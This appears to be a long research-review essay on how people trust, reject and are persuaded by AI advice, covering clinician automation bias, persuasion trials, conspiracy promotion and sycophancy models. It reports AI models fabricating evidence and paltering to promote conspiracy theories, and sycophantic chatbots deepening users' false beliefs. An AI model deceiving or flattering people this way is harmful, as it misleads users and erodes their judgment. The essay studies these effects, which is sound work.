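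According to the paper's summary, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, but much of the difference probably came from the arguments the advisers made. The human advisers were ordinary members of the public, assigned to defend an answer that contradicted their own in about half of cases. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. People talking to a human were also no better than chance at telling whether their adviser was human, so many of them can't have distrusted their adviser for being human. Comparing the AI with physics teachers would be a better test of whether people trust AI too much.

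### Clinicians

Professionals have more knowledge to help them catch a wrong answer, and more at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the best-known study of this, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The gap between each group's two figures overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions also improved accuracy.

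Qazi, Ali and colleagues extended the question to chatbots in a 2025 randomised trial. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. These physicians scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. This difference also combines the effect of losing good advice on those three cases with the effect of receiving bad advice. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

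Repeated use may also weaken the skills clinicians need to catch errors. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 multicentre colonoscopy study that found a risk of this among doctors who had been using AI. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

### How much weight do people give two AI advisers?

Experiments with numerical forecasts can also show how people weigh two advisers who disagree. The 69 participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* played city managers who had to forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. In some rounds they made a first forecast, saw two recommendations, one labelled as coming from the city's own AI and the other from a personal AI assistant, and then forecast again. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance.

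They fitted each final forecast as a weighted average of the three numbers, with weights that add up to 1. The person's first forecast got 0.35, the city's AI 0.37 and the personal AI 0.28. Someone who first said 400, and saw 500 from the city's AI and 600 from the personal AI, would be expected to finish at

0.35 × 400 + 0.37 × 500 + 0.28 × 600 = 493.

Together, the two AIs had almost twice the influence of the person's own judgment. The experiment can't establish which AI people favoured, because the personal AI's weight could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.38.

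In later rounds, the researchers set the city's AI to be wrong by exactly as much as the personal AI, in the opposite direction. If the true number was 500 and the personal AI forecast 560, the city's AI forecast 440. Anyone who ignored their own forecast and averaged the two AI forecasts would have been exactly right. People's final forecasts were still off by 24.9 on average, mostly because they kept some weight on their own first forecast or weighted the two AIs unequally. With ordinary advice they were off by 30.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping some weight on their own forecast wasn't foolish, since nobody had told participants that the AIs' errors would cancel out.

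### Does disliking AI protect people from it?

The pressetext news report *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* ("AI sceptics not protected from its influence", November 2026) described research at City St George's, University of London, which found that an aversion to AI did not reduce its influence on people's decisions. The research appears to stem from two experiments that Musso and Kappes (2023) presented in a conference poster, with 138 participants in the first and 578 in the second. Participants said which kind of adviser they preferred, then played an investment game for money over 32 or 26 rounds with advice from either an AI or a human. The researchers measured how much participants used the advice.

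This design compares what people say they prefer with what they do, which also differed in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. A person can dislike AI advice in general and still use a number she is shown when money depends on the answer.

But someone who resents AI for taking jobs may still trust it to be right about share prices. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, among people who consulted the AI, each additional standard deviation of trust in AI went with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often. Both findings are correlations, but they count against concluding from the news reports that scepticism about an AI's accuracy is useless.

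Giving people a reason to distrust an AI doesn't always make them distrust it. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds tracking the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling them that the bank stood to gain from their choice made no difference. In the previous section's disclosure experiment, by contrast, showing people the chatbot's instructions cut its influence roughly in half. A general notice about a conflict of interest may be too vague to help people decide whether a specific claim is false.

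### Rejecting advice that is right

People also ignore AI advice that would have helped them. Researchers call a general reluctance to use AI advice "algorithm aversion". *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes studies in which people said they preferred a human expert's recommendations to an AI's about money and, even more so, about health. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it.

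How often people reject correct advice depends heavily on how they receive it. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's verdict rejected about 70% of its correct advice. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests why. In the early rounds without feedback, one-line hints moved people from a wrong answer to the right one only 25% of the time, compared with 81% for conversations. Conversations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but the difference was much smaller (48%, against 32% for hints). Reasons therefore helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice in a way that a bare verdict did not.

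People can also reject advice by never asking for it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people left the chat closed for almost half the puzzles. In some rounds of the city-manager experiment, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters, and in 19.6% when it had ten characters and they had eight seconds to type it. Many had tried and run out of time, but 20 of the 69 people did not obtain it in any of the ten rounds. An experiment that shows everyone the advice cannot detect this kind of under-use.

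Whether it does more harm to follow a wrong AI or to reject a right one depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose two people each disagree with a chatbot on the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The first always adopts the chatbot's answer. The second rejects half of its wrong answers but also a fifth of its right ones. If the chatbot is right on 90 of the questions, the first person makes 10 errors and the second makes 23, 5 from accepting wrong answers and 18 from rejecting right ones. If it is right on only 50, the first makes 50 errors and the second makes 25 + 10 = 35.

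In experiments with planted errors, the AI is usually wrong far more often than a good current model would be on the same questions, so the results show how people respond to errors but not how often AI misleads them in daily life. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the AI solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without, even though the AI was wrong about half the time. Access raised accuracy by 25.2 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong, so it would have helped on average as long as the AI was right more than 14.3/(25.2 + 14.3), or about 36%, of the time. This calculation assumes that people would respond to each answer in the same way however accurate the AI was overall, and it counts every puzzle equally, whereas in a hospital one wrong answer can do more harm than many right ones do good.

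## How far can an AI that argues for a fixed view move people?

The advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had to defend an assigned answer to a question with a known solution. In persuasion trials, researchers similarly assign an AI a side to argue, but usually on matters of opinion, such as immigration policy or a presidential candidate. They usually compare the change in people's views with the change in a control group.

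This is the fixed-partner design described earlier. It can estimate how strongly an AI influences a person, but it can't show whether the two could have learned from each other. Because the AI's view is fixed, the person's gap share must be 100% if the gap closes. The AI is also instructed to persuade, whereas a chatbot answering an everyday question about tram lines usually isn't.

### How large is the effect?

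In the most demanding trial so far, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who are good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

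The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Effect, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
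| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | Several models | About 13 |

Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

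In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, the chatbot had no position to argue for, and its advice made no detectable difference. An instruction to persuade probably explains some of the contrast, though the amounts at stake were also very different.

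Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, had reached a different conclusion only months earlier. They pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But their search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. The results also varied widely between studies, so the average is weak evidence about any particular model. I would put more weight on the 2026 experiments when judging current models in conversation.

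Effects also depend on the subject. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the effects were larger than studies of political advertising usually report. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that one of the shifts was nearly 4 points out of 100 after about six minutes. This is well below the 13 points for policy proposals, perhaps because people have firmer views about who should be president than about the details of policy.

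### How much of it lasts?

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the proposals again. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

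More of the effect remained in studies with shorter follow-ups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of it remained after one month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. If the effect shrank to 39% of its size each month, less than 1% would be left after five months. Hackenburg and colleagues found about 15% left after five to ten months, so most of the loss seems to come early, and the small remainder seems fairly stable. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

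The part of the shift in opinion that lasts for months probably isn't politeness toward the researchers. Politeness could explain the 11 points that disappeared, but people also forget arguments or hear the other side.

By contrast, persuasion appeared to grow over time in a much smaller study. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately and 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings it had tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but only 26 people contributed to that comparison.

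The paper describes the effects as strengthening, but neither change between the conversation and the follow-up was statistically significant. Regression to the mean could also have moved ratings in the direction the chatbot pushed them, and the earlier comparison with similar controls supported a lasting effect only for the lowered ratings. So the study gives tentative evidence that a chatbot can lower moral ratings by about half a point for two weeks. The paper also suggests that AI persuasion may outlast ordinary social influence, but the study had no human persuaders for comparison. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is a better test, and most of the AI's effect faded there too.

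### Why AI persuades

In 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested what makes an AI persuasive, using 19 models and 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. The AI used one of eight randomly assigned strategies in each conversation. It was most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values were less persuasive than that basic instruction.

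The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. Giving the AI personal information about its partner added only about 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from tailoring messages or from interaction. The interaction result conflicts with the larger trials, where conversations were much more persuasive than single messages.

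Those counts show only a correlation, because the conditions also differed in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to a causal test by slowing the AI down and shortening its replies. Normally it answered in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. At roughly the debaters' speed and length, the AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. It then did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

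The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The debaters' results also suggest that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. Coaching increased their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only equally persuasive. If the same proportional increase in claims had the same effect for people as for the AI, the slowed AI should have been three or four points more persuasive. Either the debaters persuaded people more with each claim, or slowing the AI made it less persuasive partly for reasons other than the number of claims.

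### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 trials, an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81% of 466,769 AI claims as more accurate than not. But the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, with 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

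False claims might be part of what persuades people, or they might be a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply. David Rand, who worked on this study and the one by Lin and colleagues, favours the second explanation. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The evidence mostly supports him. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that a larger number of inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

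False claims may be as persuasive as accurate ones. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the two were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

### Does the truth have an advantage?

Policy questions rarely have a right answer, so they can't show whether it is easier to persuade people of something true. Conspiracy theories are more useful because most of them are false. This kind of study goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, and their belief fell. The study tested persuasion only toward the accepted account.

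In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and admitted those who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of the AI's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

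| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

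The AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence, except where the researchers told it to be accurate. When it was allowed to invent evidence, arguing for the truth did not consistently shift average belief more than arguing against it. Claude was better at promoting the theories and Gemini was better at debunking them, while the two versions of GPT-4o did about equally well at both. Claude also raised belief more than Gemini did, even though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's, which is further reason to doubt that lying makes a model persuasive.

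Costello and colleagues didn't include a control group in this study because earlier experiments had found almost no change among controls, but even a small drift matters when comparing effects in two directions. In *Just the Facts*, controls' belief fell by 1.4 points. If belief would have fallen that much here anyway, GPT-4o without safeguards raised it by 15.0 points and lowered it by only 10.7. The drift was probably smaller here, since these participants were unsure rather than convinced, but without a control group it is less certain that the two effects were nearly equal.

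Arguing against a theory had more effect than arguing for it on other measures. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after talking to the AI, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. It rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they are willing to believe, although the experiment measured what they intended to post, not what they actually posted.

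The experimenters also corrected the false claims, first by telling people in writing that the AI had probably misled them, then by having a second AI rebut each false statement. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is reassuring about immediate corrections, but it doesn't show whether people changed their minds because the AI's reasons had been refuted or because they no longer trusted the AI. It is also weak evidence about people who are misled by a chatbot and never corrected.

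### What an instruction to be accurate does

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but hardly affected its ability to debunk them. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model refusing to argue for the theory, which it did in 14.8% of conversations. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average.

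Their figures suggest that refusals account for less than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6 points. If belief fell by 14.4 points in the 14.8% of conversations where the model didn't argue for the theory, and rose by 4.6 points overall, it must have risen by about 7.8 points in the rest. So about 4 points of the drop came from weaker persuasion when the model did argue for the theory, and about 3 from conversations in which it didn't. This split is approximate, because the model may have refused mainly on the least plausible theories.

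Belief rose by 7.8 points even when the AI made few false claims, which shows how far true statements can mislead. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". A chatbot could argue that the tram line will open late by listing every real delay on similar projects and leaving out those that finished on time. Each claim would pass a fact-check, but the listener would still end up with the wrong forecast. Even in the unrestricted experiments, belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate.

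Telling a model to be truthful may not be enough to keep its individual claims true either. A commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025) notes that the models in the study by Lin and colleagues spread inaccuracies unevenly despite explicit instructions to be truthful.

Training may do more than instructions to stop a model from promoting falsehoods. GPT-5.2 had the same permission to lie as Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. This result reflects whether GPT-5.2 will argue for falsehoods, not how persuasively it can. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) found the same ambiguity in automated tests of persuasion. Nine such tests ranked 15 models quite differently (an average rank correlation of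 0.25), partly because some models refused some of the tasks.

### Is this learning or deference?

It seems encouraging that people move further when they get more evidence, because this suggests they are responding to reasons and not just to the AI's say-so. Telling people that they are talking to an AI also seems to matter little. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which belief fell whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI, and the experiments on labels and on arguments without evidence had consistent results.

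But Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why more claims might persuade better, and their data can't separate them. Every claim could add a little, more claims could make it likelier that one of them matters to this particular person, or people could treat a long list as a sign that the case is strong. In the third case people aren't weighing the claims at all, which is close to deference. A variant of the flawed-argument test suggested earlier could check for this by keeping the number of claims the same and making half of them irrelevant.

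Even someone who weighs the claims may be accepting them on trust. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes makes one every 23 seconds, which leaves no time to look any of them up, and people in these experiments could hardly tell the true claims from the false ones. So people in a persuasion trial can change their views a lot in response to reasons without improving what they believe.

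### When people seem not to move

The results of Jiang and colleagues' debates don't conflict with the persuasion trials, although the team's conclusion that people barely changed their views seems hard to reconcile with a 13-point effect. By the rough estimate given earlier, people in the debates moved toward the AI by at least 14% of the scale's length with the standard chatbot and about 10% with the personalised one. These estimates have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In the 2025 political trials, people who initially disagreed with the AI moved 15.2 points out of 100 on average.

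A better reason to expect small effects in real life is that persuasive conversations may be less common there than in these trials. The trial participants had agreed to a paid conversation about politics or conspiracy theories, while perhaps few people in the eight-week study described earlier had a persuasive conversation.

How much people move may also depend on whether they think the AI could change its mind. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which an AI tried to change people's views while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used words like "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They were also more easily persuaded. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they see little point in arguing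 with a machine they think won't change its view, and that when they don't argue, they don't remind themselves why they disagreed.

The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people received a one-way message. That could explain why labels made no difference in the experiment on AI-written policy messages, where nobody could reply.

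If Tomaino is right, fixing the AI's view stops researchers from measuring the person's influence and may also make her easier to persuade. A person who senses that the AI won't change its view may hold back objections that would have protected her own. An AI open to persuasion would need those same objections to learn from her. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to an AI that can change its position or one that can't, and separately varying whether they tell people it can. Comparing the groups would show how much people move because the AI's view is fixed and how much because they believe it is.

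## What happens when each side keeps moving the other?

Suppose the person in the tram example begins at 30 and the chatbot at 80. She tells the chatbot that she expects a delay, and it agrees and drops to 18. This encourages her, and she drops to 18 too. The chatbot's agreement has made her much more certain of the delay she already expected. But if we compare only their starting and final numbers, the chatbot seems to have given way to a person who resisted it, because she finished further from 80 than she started.

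Certainty can also rise without any change in the rating. Under the earlier formula for updating a belief that rests on *S* observations, someone whose 30% rests on ten observations should go up to about 36% when she sees a similar line open on time. If a chatbot's agreement makes her feel as if she has twenty observations, the same news raises her only to about 33%. She would answer 30% both before and after the conversation, so researchers would notice the difference only if they gave her new evidence.

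### How an echo turns into evidence

The drop from 30% to 18% can follow from Bayes' rule if she mistakes the chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion. She starts with odds of 7 to 3 that the line will open late. Suppose she thinks the chatbot would predict a delay 80% of the time if the line will be late, and 40% of the time if it won't. Its prediction then doubles her odds to 14 to 3, which leaves an 18% chance of opening on time. If she treats three such replies as independent opinions, her odds reach 56 to 3, and the chance falls to about 5%.

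If the chatbot always repeats her, it would have predicted a delay whether or not the line will be late, so her credence should stay at 30. If she knows that it repeats her half the time and makes its own prediction the rest of the time, she should expect it to predict a delay 90% of the time when the line will be late and 70% when it won't. Her odds of a delay should then rise to 9 to 3, and her credence that the line will be on time should fall to 25. So people can learn from a chatbot that sometimes repeats their views, as long as they know roughly how often it does.

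A chatbot can produce the same effect with examples instead of opinions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a person who has some evidence, picks a hypothesis with a probability equal to her credence in it, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot then supplies data that would be typical if her hypothesis were true. She updates by Bayes' rule, but assumes the data came from the world.

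Suppose 100 people start at 30 on the tram claim. About 30 tell the chatbot the line will be on time, and 70 say it will be late. The chatbot gives news of good progress 60% of the time to those who said "on time" and 40% of the time to the others. So 46 people get good news and rise to 39, while 54 get bad news and fall to 22. The average is still exactly 30. Batista and Griffiths prove in general that the average belief after the chatbot's data equals the average belief before.

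Individuals do move, though. If the process continues, about 30 of the 100 will become almost certain that the line will open on time, and about 70 almost certain that it will be late, regardless of when it actually opens. Researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that nobody had moved.

The result depends on people voicing each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If all 100 people named the more likely outcome, a delay, the average would fall to 29 after one round and keep falling.

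### A test with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's classic puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

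| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The results for confidence strongly support the model. People who saw only sequences that fitted their rule became more confident, although few of them had found the true rule. Every sequence in the first three groups also satisfied the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without showing them anything false.

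The results for discovery are less clear. The difference between people who saw sequences that confirmed their rules and people who saw sequences that broke them could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14). People who saw random sequences found the rule much more often than those who used the uninstructed chatbot. More people in the random group quit before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences), but even if everyone who quit had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been roughly 25%.

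Batista and Griffiths call the uninstructed chatbot statistically equivalent to the one told to confirm people's rules. But when comparing how often people discovered the correct rule, they counted differences of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is more than either group's success rate. The uninstructed chatbot may also not have been flattering people, since they acknowledge that a model might treat a stated rule as a request for more examples of it.

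### Can a perfectly rational user be misled?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. The user wants to know whether a claim is true. It is, but she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her credence in it.
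2. The chatbot looks up two facts, each of which supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and invents a fact if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. She updates by Bayes' rule, as if every reply were an impartial report.

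Each reply either multiplies or divides her odds of the falsehood by 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in it once she has received 12 more replies for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π.

An impartial chatbot (π = 0) almost never caused a spiral. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reached one half at π = 1. At that point the replies carried no information about the world, so the user was as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer. False information alone therefore doesn't explain the result, since spirals were more common when the replies followed the user's opinion and then influenced her next one.

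Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first, limiting the chatbot to true facts, lowered the rate. The rate still rose with π, because the chatbot could choose which facts to mention. When the claim is true, each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so at least one of two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the user voices the falsehood, a fully sycophantic chatbot can back her up with a true fact in 64% of rounds, while an impartial one would do so in 40%. Once π is above about 0.42, the true facts she hears after voicing the falsehood support it more often than not.

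The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She started out thinking that every value of π was equally likely, and estimated π from the replies while she judged the claim. Spirals became much rarer. A chatbot that could invent facts led to more spirals than an impartial one only when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, she soon noticed that the chatbot agreed with everything and stopped learning from it, so her confidence in the claim stayed near 50%.

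Combining the remedies also kept the rate low, but from π = 0.2 upward the rate was above the impartial level. An informed user was more vulnerable to the chatbot that stuck to facts than to the one that invented them, probably because selected facts look more like honest reports. She knows the chatbot's strategy but not which replies it selected to please her, so she has to discount all of them, and in some conversations she will discount too little.

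The remaining effect is small, however. If the informed user understands the chatbot correctly, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. This limit follows from Bayes' rule for anyone who starts out 50% sure. The high rates occur for the uninformed user, who updates ideally but is wrong about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues point out that small rates still matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

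The simulated user's only source of information is also the chatbot. A real person might talk to a friend or read the contractor's letter, which could break the spiral. But real people don't always discount a chatbot they distrust. The paper cites two men who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and continued to spiral anyway. The delusional chats described earlier are consistent with this kind of loop, but they can't show how much sycophancy contributed.

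*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) simulates conversations in which both sides escalate. A user wonders whether colleagues left them out of a team lunch on purpose, and both the user's and the chatbot's messages grow more paranoid. But a language model also played the user, so the simulation is weak evidence about people.

### Do chatbots make people more extreme in practice?

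If people treat agreement as evidence, talking to a sycophantic chatbot should push those who lean opposite ways further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested this with 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

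The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. Without a chatbot, their decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart on average, and talking to the ordinary chatbot cut this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% expected the gap to widen.

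A second chatbot had instructions to be more sycophantic, and 77% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. It reduced the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sycophancy therefore pushes people apart, but in the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed it. The paper's explanation is that people expect some flattery and allow for it, like the person who goes from 30 to 25 in the example above. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among frequent AI users than among other people.

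Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the reverse effect. One-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that a single exchange left people more convinced that they were in the right in a personal conflict.

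Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study compared. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that the standard models Rathje and colleagues tested had no effect on attitudes. It also reports that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one designed to be the opposite, so their result doesn't show how using an ordinary chatbot compares with using none. The studies also covered different topics. Few people have a settled opinion about an unfamiliar investment puzzle, so a chatbot can easily tell them something new. They know far more about their own quarrels, and the chatbot is given only their side.

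Future chatbots could be more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* checked 102 other models, including some released in 2026, and found that all of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations, with no upward trend since 2024. Its participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. But in Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people given a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones, partly because it made them feel understood. People may therefore want more agreement than a balanced chatbot gives, but not more than current chatbots provide.

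### Repeated conversations

Influence may also grow as people get used to a chatbot or as it learns about them. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes how a longer history makes a model more likely to mirror the user's framing and viewpoint. If so, a person who returns every day might hear more and more of her own opinions.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For some participants, the chatbot was given no information about them. For others, it had summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the rest, a profile based on a long questionnaire.

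Most of the changes had little to do with personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. People with a personalised chatbot were about 0.4 standard deviations less willing to take its advice on the first day, but this difference had narrowed considerably by the fifth.

The researchers suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. But the chatbot that used summaries had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise probably caused the difference in that group, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote.

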